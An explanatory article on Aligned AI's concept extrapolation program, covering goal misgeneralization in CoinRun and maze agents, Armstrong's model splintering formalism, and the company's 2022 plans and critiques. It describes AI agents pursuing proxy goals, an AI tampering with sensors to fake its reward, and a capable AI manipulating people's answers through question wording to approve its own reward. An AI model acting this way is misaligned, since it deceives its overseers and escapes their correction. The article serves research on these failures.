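# Concept extrapolation: Aligned AI's alignment program and its CoinRun claims

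## Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun game

Concept extrapolation is a research program in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Stuart Armstrong began the program and has pursued it through Aligned AI, a company he co-founded with Rebecca Gorman. It addresses a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In 2023, Aligned AI announced that it had solved the CoinRun problem.

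### How a trained agent comes to have a goal

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. The reward function, usually written R, is the designers' formal statement of what they want. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network over millions of steps so that the policy collects more reward.

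Training keeps whatever computation earned reward in the training environments. It does not copy R into the network, and the computation it keeps may have little to do with R in other environments. Designers nearly always use a system in conditions that differ somewhat from its training conditions, which machine learning researchers call distribution shift.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail under distribution shift. In a capability generalization failure, the policy's skills break down and it does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, its skills carry over but it pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by a DeepMind team (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), describes an experiment in which one agent shows both failures. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order,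 and during training a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead of it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully navigated the obstacles to follow it and collected one penalty after another. An agent that did nothing, or moved at random, would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent did worse than that because it was competent, and this is the main reason alignment researchers treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem.

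### The definition

Aligned AI's own paper on the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, gives a compact formal version. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward, the proxy. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ the set of test environments, and write π(R) for a policy that earns as much R as possible. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is an R′ for which

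- on E, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R);
- on E′, π ≈ π(R′), while π and π(R) clearly differ.

In training, an agent that pursued R perfectly would behave the same as one that pursued R′ perfectly, and the trained agent behaves like both. In the test environments, those two ideal agents would behave differently, and the trained agent behaves like the one pursuing R′. Someone who watched only the training runs would have no reason to suspect a problem.

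The definition concerns behavior. Shah and colleagues stress that it does not require the network to have an internal representation of a goal, let alone a desire. The definition does require that the system be able to carry out the intended task in the test setting. If the system cannot, the case counts as a failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish goal-directed behavior from malfunction. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is maximizing a reward, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still scores badly, its goal has misgeneralized. They tried the test on paths constructed for the purpose in a small grid world. The test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and a 0.0674 probability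 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, as they acknowledge, so in a game like CoinRun researchers diagnose misgeneralization by watching what agents do and running experiments that distinguish between possible goals.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from the more familiar problem of specification gaming, in which designers write a faulty reward function and the system exploits the fault. In goal misgeneralization, every reward the agent received was correct, but the rewards weren't varied enough to single out one goal.

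### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built at OpenAI to measure how much agents memorize the levels they train on. It was only later used to illustrate goal misgeneralization. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are moving monsters and stationary hazards such as lava. The level ends when the character touches a monster or hazard, reaches the coin, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image of the area around its character. A generator builds each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

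Cobbe and colleagues found that agents generalized much better when they trained on a wider variety of levels. With the better of the two network designs they compared in full, agents trained on 100 levels succeeded on 99.4 percent of those levels but only 66.6 percent of unseen ones. Agents with an unlimited supply of training levels succeeded on 98.3 percent of unseen levels. By the ordinary standard of machine learning, training on enough levels had solved the problem of generalizing to new ones. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, seen or unseen, so the 98.3 percent success rate could not show whether the agents were going for the coin or running to the right.

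### The 2022 experiment

Langosco and colleagues separated the two. They first posted the work in 2021, using the term "objective robustness failure", and presented it at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Each agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which was ample by the standard of the 2018 results. For the test, the researchers changed only the coin's position, moving it to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally passing the coin on the way. This pattern held across ten training runs with different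 random starting conditions.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers computed how often a policy would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that. Training with a fixed coin may have left them slightly sensitive to it, though the researchers do not explain the gap. Because agents can collect the coin by accident, the raw share of coins collected is a poor measure of what an agent is pursuing, and this problem applies to every later CoinRun result.

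Running right is only one of several descriptions that fit the agents' behavior. They could equally have been heading for the tall wall that closes each level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. A single training run with a correct reward function had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the policy and one in the critic.

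To test a remedy, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20 percent of levels. Randomizing 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun.

The remedy is less reliable than the CoinRun result alone suggests. In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. Here too, the agent went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer earned full reward. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

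Placing the coin at random in the rewarded training levels largely fixes the problem. The CoinRun result posed a harder challenge for other researchers, which was to train an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is, even though the coin is always on the right in the rewarded levels.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Goal misgeneralization happens because the training data fits several goals equally well, a problem called underspecification. In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end always earn the same reward, so a hundred thousand levels give no more evidence about which goal was intended than ten do. The extra levels teach the agent to jump better, but that only makes it better at pursuing whichever goal it has learned.

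Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this point into a theorem. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can do badly there by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale rewards so that the most an agent can earn on a level is 1. Real training never finds the perfect policy, so suppose it stops within ε of the best possible average reward. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, where the proxy's ideal behavior is also ideal for the true goal. Its average loss is therefore at most α, and if α is no larger than ε, training may end with this policy and count as a success.

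When the coin is always at the right, α is zero. The condition then holds for any ε, even zero, so even perfect optimization could produce an agent that runs past the coin. The theorem proves only that the wrong goal can remain after training. The likelihood of this and the amount of corrective data a designer needs both depend on what kind of solution the network tends to find. A few atypical levels are enough in CoinRun, but the maze requires far more data.

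### Simplicity bias

When two goals fit the data equally well, the usual explanation for which one a network learns is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the easier of two equally predictive features. Armstrong and colleagues write without qualification that the AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. "Keep going right" is much simpler to learn than "go to the coin", which requires the network to recognize and locate a small object against changing scenery.

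*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post, offers a reason to expect this. A simple goal constrains fewer of the network's adjustable parameters, so a larger region of the space of possible networks implements it. If the simple goal were a surface in a room and the other goal a line, a search wandering through the room would be more likely to hit the surface. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy can also be easier to learn because it comes up more often than the real goal. They trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes full of keys, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including keys for which there was no chest.

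The evidence that simplicity generally determines which goal an agent learns is weaker. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents detected the goal through one particular color channel of the image, the choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with only a different random seed could reverse the preference. Dorn and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no explicable reason for the choice.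 Simplicity is a plausible explanation for CoinRun, where results agreed across ten seeds, but it does not reliably predict what another system will learn, and a designer who relies on the intended goal also being the simplest one is taking a risk.

### What the known remedies require

More varied training data works when designers can foresee what will vary. Shah and colleagues doubt that they can, since even in image classification the relevant variety is often missing from the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would automate the search with an adversary that keeps choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that always runs to the corner would then soon be trained on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization for any change within the available range of levels. In their experiments, existing methods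 of this type did better than standard training but still failed in some cases. The approach assumes that levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals are available before deployment, and that the reward on those levels can be trusted.

Shah and colleagues also describe a different approach, in which the system keeps all the functions that fit the training data and defers to a human where their outputs differ. Such a system could be too cautious if it acted only when all the outputs matched. Concept extrapolation belongs to this second family of approaches. It is meant for cases where the agent can observe the new levels but gets no reward there to show which goal was intended.

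## Model splintering and concept extrapolation, 2020 to 2022

Concept extrapolation grew out of a broader theory that Armstrong, a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out in 2020. The theory concerns what happens to a goal when a better or wider model of the world replaces the one in which it was stated. Armstrong called the problem model splintering, in which a concept that was well defined in one model divides into several when the world or the model changes. He argued that most AI safety problems are forms of it, but warned that an idea that seems to explain everything deserves some suspicion.

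*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the concept of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because it went along with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Modern surgery broke that connection. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People have since moved to a definition based on brain death, and a technology that could repair brains would force them to change it again.

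### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a description of models general enough to cover Newtonian mechanics, the gas laws and the decision problems used in reinforcement learning. What these have in common, he observed, is that knowing some facts lets you deduce others, at least with some probability. He therefore wrote a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where

- F is the set of features the model keeps track of, such as pressure or color;
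- E is the set of environments in which the model holds, each one a combination of feature values;
- Q is a probability distribution over those environments, which turns knowledge of some features into predictions about others.

In the ideal gas model, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, Q is the ideal gas law, and E is the range of ordinary conditions in which the law works.

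A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covers and does better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q turns an environment in the finer model into one in M by dropping the extra detail. For gases, the finer model adds the volume that the molecules take up, which differs from one gas to another. The single environment "a liter of gas at standard temperature and pressure" in M becomes several environments in the finer model, such as a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen.

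Suppose R is a reward in the coarse model. A reward R* in the finer model is a refactoring of R if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* that corresponds to an old one. R* must therefore equal R in the old cases, but it can take any value in new ones. If R has several natural refactorings that clearly differ, the refinement splinters the reward. The same test works for a concept if we treat it as a reward of 1 where the concept applies and 0 where it does not.

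This approach differs from much theoretical work on AI, which starts with an ideal reasoner and asks how to approximate it. One such ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. AIXI would get from classical to quantum physics by moving probability from some programs to others. But it does that after every observation, so this change wouldn't stand out as a time to reconsider its goals. Armstrong also pointed out that nobody has a complete moral theory for a machine to approximate. People have rules of thumb and some sense of how to extend them, so he thought the step from one imperfect model to the next deserved more study.

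### A worked example

Armstrong's main example, borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, involves "rubes", which are red cubes, and "bleggs", which are blue eggs. Suppose an AI earns 1 for each red object. In training, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. The AI then moves to a wider world, where color and shape vary independently, with a model that tracks both. These are some of the rewards that fit its training perfectly:

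| Candidate reward | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Count cubes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half for red, half for cube | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Count objects that are both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count objects that are either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns are the training data, on which all five candidates agree, but the candidates differ on red eggs and blue cubes. If the wider world contained no such objects, the AI could add shape to its model without splintering anything, since the candidates would agree on everything it encountered.

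The table leaves out stranger candidates, such as "count red objects, except for this one here". That rule also fits the training data, but if such rules were allowed, every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore considered only natural refactorings, meaning those with a simple expression in terms of the model's features. He admitted that this definition relies on vague terms. Someone has to decide how simple the expression must be, and its simplicity depends on which features the model uses. A rule that is simple in terms of "temperature" may be complicated in terms of "difference from standard temperature".

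Sometimes the unnatural extension is the right one. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two objects alone, but the naturalness condition rules out that sort of exception. The robot would need to track enough of its surroundings to work out why a display case matters.

The order in which a model gains features also matters. Suppose the AI first enters the wider world with a model that tracks only color, and adds shape later. "Count red objects" has one natural extension at each step, so the AI never notices an ambiguity. If it instead goes directly from its training data to the full model, it finds both "red" and "cube". Armstrong concluded that an AI should always check for splintering against its original training environment, never against its own earlier extensions.

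The training data doesn't determine which row of the table is correct. A supervisor could settle this by scoring one red egg and one blue cube, since no two of the five candidates give the same pair of scores. If no supervisor is available, Armstrong's follow-up, *Reward splintering for AI design*, suggests asking why people cared about the concept in the first place. For example, people value happiness as an inner state, so when someone's expression doesn't match how they feel, an AI should go by the feeling. It could also use people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish for consistency or for treating similar cases alike. If several answers still remain, Armstrong would have the AI adopt a cautious mixture of them and accept that there is nothing more to learn.

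### Detecting a split

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that deals with people one at a time and earns a reward when they click "I'm happy with that interaction". The AI then starts tracking whether people smile, and finds that smiles and clicks nearly always went together in its past data. The reward could now mean either clicks or smiles, but the AI can pursue both at once. The reward splinters only when the AI meets people who smile but leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

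To measure the split, Armstrong gives each candidate reward Rᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is higher if the candidate fits the labeled data closely and is simple to express. Let V(R) be the most an agent could expect to earn if it pursued R alone. The measure is then

Σ wᵢV(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢRᵢ),

the difference between what the candidates could earn if the agent served each one separately and what it can earn by serving their weighted mixture. The difference is never negative. Suppose that an agent can collect ten objects, and that "count red" and "count cubes" each have a weight of one half. If red cubes are available, it can earn 10 under either candidate and 10 under the mixture, so the measure is 0. If it can find only red eggs and blue cubes, it can still earn 10 under either candidate alone, but each object is worth only ½ under the mixture. The most it can earn is 5, and the measure rises to 5.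 The AI would conclude that its reward had splintered once the measure passed some threshold. As the first case shows, the measure stays at zero as long as one course of action satisfies every candidate, even if they disagree about objects the agent has no need to collect.

Armstrong's 2020 account describes other signs that an AI has left its training conditions. Suppose the AI learns to detect the metal inside the objects. Every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, but outside training the metals are often reversed. The AI can recognize the change because the training reward no longer has a single natural extension, even though neither it nor its supervisor had noticed the metals during training. People can also write down what they think the AI's internal categories mean, for instance that it recognizes pandas by where the white and black hair is. The AI would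 not train on this description, but it would raise an alarm when its category and the description stopped matching.

All these methods assume that the AI's model already contains the feature that separates the candidates, or will contain it before the difference causes harm.

Once an AI has detected a split, Armstrong would have it become more cautious, in proportion to how badly its reward has splintered, and ask people for the information that best separates the candidate rewards. He recognized that asking would eventually stop working, because a capable AI may be able to predict that different wordings of a question will get opposite answers. By choosing the wording, it would in effect choose its own reward and get people to approve it. Training the AI to recognize manipulative questions helps for a while. But if the AI kept improving, it would eventually be able to get any answer it liked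 with questions that passed as honest, including questions about what counts as manipulation. Armstrong proposes that the AI then extend its values by its own judgment, perhaps with some added caution. The scheme therefore depends most on the AI having learned good values by the time people can no longer correct it.

### How splintering relates to distribution shift

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind DeepMind's later paper on goal misgeneralization, summarized the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He read it as a more formal way to study distribution shift. Armstrong would have researchers examine a system's old model, its new model, and how each old environment divides into several new ones, whereas they usually say only that the system has left its training distribution. Shah's example of a splintered reward was honor, which people once treated as one idea but has since divided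 into several more specific ones. He thought the approach could be fruitful for people who wanted a more formal treatment, and he was glad to see work on the problem.

Another commenter thought the connection between model splintering and distribution shift was weak. He described a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by color. A white cat is outside its training distribution, but seeing one does not change the classifier's features or probabilities. Splintering, he argued, happens only when a learning system revises its own model. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. The commenter answered that preventing the first means controlling the system's environment, while preventing the second means limiting how it revises its model. He agreed that the remedies after a failure, such as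 switching the agent off, might be much the same. Armstrong said he was mostly interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspected that it was out of distribution, ideally without being turned off.

Armstrong's formalism covers the white cat, because a model that keeps its features and takes in new environments counts as a refinement. But the commenter had found a real gap between the theory and most existing systems when he noted that the set of features in most neural networks never changes. The CoinRun agents of 2022 had the same networks when the coin moved as when it stood by the wall, and nothing in them detected that "coin" and "right-hand end" no longer coincided, although an observer could see this. To apply the theory to such an agent, someone has to add a process that compares the new levels with the old ones and identifies what has changed.

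### From splintering to extrapolation

At first Armstrong used "model splintering" for both the problem and the work on solving it. In March 2022, he and Gorman separated the terms, and the primer by Franklin and colleagues keeps the distinction. Concept extrapolation, the response to model splintering, is the ability to take a concept, feature or goal learned in a narrow setting and extend it safely to a wider one. Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a reward function, goal or preference invalid, and value extrapolation is the response to it.

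Franklin and colleagues claim that any concept without a purely mathematical definition can splinter, because ordinary concepts are labels for bundles of correlated features. In one of their examples, researchers found that a classifier meant to detect collapsed lungs in medical images was instead detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Franklin and colleagues argue in the primer that AI systems need concept extrapolation, and recommend retraining them during deployment and testing them on varied data. They do not give a procedure for extrapolating when the new data comes without answers.

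One reader asked Armstrong and Gorman how splintering differed from underspecification, which machine learning researchers already studied. The two overlap heavily, but underspecification is a property of the training data, while splintering happens later, when a new model or situation makes the difference between the competing concepts matter.

Armstrong and Gorman wanted to show that the idea could help with other approaches to AI safety. Their first example was attainable utility preservation, a method developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues that discourages an AI from changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Its formula is meant to stand in for two vaguer ideas, limiting the AI's power and its side effects, and in typical situations it does. Armstrong and Gorman argue that in more general situations an AI can satisfy the formula and still gain power or cause side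 effects. On their account, "power" and "preserving attainable utility" are like "red" and "cube" in that they coincide in the cases the designers had in mind but not in others. This explains why the formula fails, but repairing it would require an AI that could extend the concept of power to unfamiliar situations, and designers had used a formula because that concept was hard to define.

Wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal that measures its success, fits the pattern more directly. Suppose an AI is rewarded for lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. As long as it cannot tamper with the sensors, the readings match the real concentration. Once it can, the two can differ, and the AI has to "choose" between cleaner air and false readings. In 2020, Armstrong proposed that the AI's model represent each property of the world separately from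 the detector's report of it. An AI that could imagine the two differing would recognize that its reward was ambiguous, and could stop to ask for clarification.

In September 2022, on episode 18 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Armstrong explained that wireheading is also hard to rule out on the evidence. Suppose an AI learns from videos of people, with high rewards for videos of happy people and low rewards for videos of sad ones. The hypothesis that the reward is for the videos themselves will always fit the training data best, because it fits perfectly. Armstrong believed that the hypothesis about real people would rank close behind it, because an AI with a good model of the world would find it much easier to connect the videos to human happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, designers might be able to rule out the wireheading hypothesis and find that the next best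 one was what they wanted. He called this a strong belief that he had not proven, and gave about 40 percent odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough to exclude it.

### Whether extrapolation is possible and unique

When Filan asked when extrapolation is possible, Armstrong said that no theory showed it could be done and none showed it had to fail. He said it is easy when the old concept approximated something simple, as often happens in physics, but he could also construct toy cases in which it fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice does too much harm. He used a historical example as evidence that values can be extended. The men who wrote that "all men are created equal" did not have votes for women in mind, yet he saw a fairly direct connection between that sentence and the suffragettes. Such examples show that people sometimes extend a value in a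 way that later generations endorse, but those generations are judging by the values they inherited. Armstrong acknowledged that what counts as extrapolating well is itself a value judgment that has to be extrapolated.

The formalism does little to settle the matter. In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong had restated it in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, though he said he was not fully sold on category theory as a tool. He told Filan that the result was so general that it could describe almost any change of model, whether or not extrapolation worked. This had reassured him that no change of worldview fell outside the theory. He did not know whether it was useful for anything beyond thinking, and he thought the difficulty of extrapolating human values was mainly an experimental question.

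Armstrong also did not think that extrapolations are always unique. The Newtonian concept of mass has one clear successor in relativity, but the everyday concept of temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists define and the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and Armstrong suggested that this would be harder if Neanderthals were still around in large numbers. An AI with several possible extrapolations could combine them instead of choosing one, by adding up the logarithms of the candidate values. Further gains on any one value would then count for less, and neglecting one entirely would greatly reduce the total. Armstrong said that people disagree about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that hardly any of their answers lead to a world without art or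 a world without people.

### The blockchain objection

Filan's hardest question concerned features that change all the time. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, is longer nearly every day than ever before. Suppose that someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that they will go on wanting it. Another is that they want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both fit everything the person has ever done, but they become opposites once the blockchain reaches that length, so a cautious mixture of the two has no shared preference to draw on.

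Armstrong conceded that mixing does not work for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder for a fuller method. He mainly replied that a preference for the flip should leave some trace, such as a remark about cashing out, and that the AI should ignore the flip if there is no trace. He added that strange extrapolations tend to cancel, since for every candidate that reverses a value, another doubles it. Filan asked why the average would not be zero, if one candidate is positive and another negative. If a value X is equally likely to stay at X, flip to −X or double to 2X, the average is two-thirds of X, which has the same sign as X. But that depends on giving the flip no more weight than the other outcomes, and the dispute was about what justifies the weights.

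Armstrong compared the difficulty to the philosophical problem of induction, which asks why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. He would base the starting weights on simplicity, on the observation that other human values do not suddenly reverse, and on what people say when asked whether they would want their own to. Filan asked how a programmer would write this down. Armstrong suggested scoring each extrapolation on several such criteria and choosing the one with the best overall score. This outlines a method, but it works only if the AI already knows a good deal about which changes matter to people. People generalize past irrelevant changes every day, so the objection does not show that extrapolation is impossible, but it does show that fitting the training data and keeping an open mind are not enough.

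### One method or many, and the role of human correction

Filan also asked whether a single method would handle every case, from sorting pictures of faces to extending the idea of legal equality. Armstrong said it might, but that the answer would have to come from experience. Aligned AI had started with images because they were the simplest nontrivial case. He did not expect to scale an image method up to a superintelligent system, but he hoped the experiments would help produce a theory solid enough to rely on for such a system.

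He had already taken one idea from them, which he explained with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In each labeled picture, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit could also be used to tell the pictures apart, so there are hundreds of possible concepts. If the unlabeled data contains many pictures with a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful division is between top and bottom. If it contains pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit differ, another division becomes useful. The unlabeled data shows which features vary independently in practice, and so which of the many possible extrapolations are worth considering.

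Armstrong regarded corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, as itself a concept in need of extrapolation, because people know what a well-intentioned human assistant is like and want to extend that idea to a machine far more capable than they are. But many proposals for corrigible AI involve replacing one set of goals with another. Armstrong wanted an AI whose goals develop as its knowledge grows, so that each change would look in hindsight like an ordinary response to evidence. He noted that agents that do not behave like this have well-known theoretical problems.

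Armstrong also thought that people had misunderstood the role of human feedback. Many assumed that the plan was to list the possible extrapolations and have a person choose. He called this a stopgap for current systems, which know much less than the people supervising them. He saw getting the right extrapolation onto the list as one of the bigger challenges. Standard machine learning methods produce only one candidate, and methods that train several models together produce a few more. He said that most of the problem was already solved if an AI was hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people.

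## Aligned AI's plan and the first outside judgments, 2022

By early 2022, Armstrong had a theory of how concepts break down when the world changes, but no working method for extending them. He decided to develop one at a company in Oxford, which he announced that February in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Aligned AI*, describes it as a benefit corporation, a business committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. A reader of the announcement asked whether it was a British or an American benefit corporation, who the other founders were and how much capital it had. Armstrong replied that it was based in the UK for the time being and that Gorman was the other co-founder, but he did not answer the question about capital.

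### Why a business

In early March, Armstrong's post *We're Aligned AI, AMA* invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money. One reader asked why Aligned AI was a company and not a charity. Gorman replied that when she and Armstrong did research together, she would ask him how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. They intended Aligned AI to get the research into those other developers' systems.

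Gorman also hoped that a business would attract strong researchers. Many talented people in the movement were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate much of their salaries. She wanted them to be able to earn that kind of money while working on alignment.

The same reader wondered whether anyone would buy the product if governments did not require it. Gorman compared it to the design software for bridges and skyscrapers, which she said engineers would use without any regulation because they want their structures to stay up. She expected companies to pay for AI that spared them legal settlements and bad publicity. Aligned AI did not yet have such a product. It was starting with the research, which she likened to working out the principles of civil engineering before writing the software.

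The comparison is weaker for the dangers that worried the founders most. A company whose image classifier fails will see the failure and want it fixed. It has less reason to pay for protection against a failure that would appear only in a far more capable system. The founders therefore needed a method that would help with both kinds of failure.

### Necessary and almost sufficient

The founders believed they had found one in value extrapolation, the part of concept extrapolation concerned with goals and preferences. They argued that it was necessary for alignment as follows:

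1. People can easily give examples of what they want from an AI, such as actions with low or high impact, or suggestions that are safe or dangerous. These examples amount to a training set.
2. Definitions that divide the examples correctly, whether a person or an algorithm produced them, fail when applied to situations in general.
3. A powerful AI will face situations unlike any of the examples, and it has to estimate their value, if only to avoid the bad ones.
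4. An AI therefore cannot be aligned unless it can extend values from the examples to new situations.

Nate Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. That July, he quoted much of this argument in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and went on to criticize the plan the founders had built on it.

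The claim that value extrapolation is necessary is hard to deny, partly because it is so broad. Armstrong counted any division of situations into desirable and undesirable as a value judgment. By that definition, almost every way of getting an AI to behave well in new conditions involves value extrapolation. The main alternative is to keep AI systems out of such conditions, for instance by using only narrow systems for separate tasks. But a claim this broad gives no reason to prefer Aligned AI's methods to anyone else's.

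The founders gave a much shorter argument for "almost sufficient". An AI that could extrapolate values would draw correct conclusions from imperfectly defined human data, so its designers would only have to supply basic information about what people value. This explains how an AI might work out what people want, but not what would make it act on the answer, so "almost" leaves out a large problem. Getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for is known as inner alignment, and the CoinRun agents show that it can fail even when the reward is correct. When a reader asked what would make the company's work more successful, Armstrong listed progress on inner alignment, among other things.

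The founders also had to show that progress on value extrapolation was possible. They acknowledged that it overlapped with several established fields, such as detecting unfamiliar data and learning reward functions, but said they had had to develop most of the key concepts themselves. Armstrong expected that solving a tenth of the problem their way would bring more than a tenth of the progress, because value extrapolation would make most other safety methods easier.

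The announcement also cited people's skill at extending their own values. One commenter doubted that this was good evidence. He argued that people extrapolate well when they live among many others of similar ability and gain from cooperating with them, and when those who go badly wrong usually lose their power before they can do terrible harm. A superintelligent AI, he added, might be under none of these constraints. Armstrong said he did not put much weight on the human example, except as something to investigate. He wondered whether an AI's designers could reproduce the social conditions if human skill depended on them.

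### From limited AI to the first AGI

The founders based their commercial plan on the view that superintelligence would probably come soon after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what people can. That would leave little time to develop safety methods, and the developers of the first AGI might refuse to add them afterwards. The founders therefore thought alignment methods had to be in general use before anyone built an AGI.

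Aligned AI planned to start by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. Companies already wanted algorithms that would not misbehave when conditions changed, and that would become cautious and ask for guidance when a situation was ambiguous. Sales would bring in money and test the method. Once the service was widely used, the company would gradually upgrade it to a full alignment process.

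This reasoning affected the choice of experiments. Armstrong told Filan on AXRP that the company had considered starting with CoinRun, but that image classification was easier and had some potential commercial uses.

The plan assumes later upgrades will be improvements to the first product. If aligning an AGI takes a different kind of method, wide use of the early service would give the company customers and a reputation, but not a partial solution to alignment. Most of the technical criticism in 2022 concerned this assumption.

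### Early questions about the theory

Some readers of the announcement could not see what was new. One said that correctly extrapolating human values was just Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates an idealized version of the person and derives the values from it, while his own extrapolates features and concepts from one model to another. He said his method could begin without knowing anything about human psychology, or even that humans exist. This answers the objection, since the two proposals have different starting points and need different information.

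Another reader, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, downvoted the announcement because it did not explain what had convinced Armstrong that the problem was now solvable. Armstrong answered that the problem was central to alignment, so a single error would not make progress on it worthless, and that success with some key concepts suggested it was ripe for more. These were reasons to work on the problem, but Armstrong did not name a discovery that made success more likely than before, which is what the reader had asked for.

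A third reader asked how the company would know when it had succeeded. The founders said at first that they would have to understand the insides of the algorithm and prove theorems about it, since watching its behavior would not be enough. When the reader asked what they would want to find there, they compared the problem to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know that it could land on the moon. NASA could point to the related problems it had solved, the laws of physics and a plan that engineers had tried to find fault with. For value extrapolation, the equivalent evidence would include

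- success wherever a full test is possible, such as an AI that runs a school well from a list of human moral principles;
- success on testable parts of harder problems;
- models of how extrapolation works in extreme situations, with strong arguments that the models are correct;
- a much better theoretical understanding of extrapolation in general;
- failed attempts by the company to break the method;
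- inspections of the AI's internal workings that find what the researchers expected.

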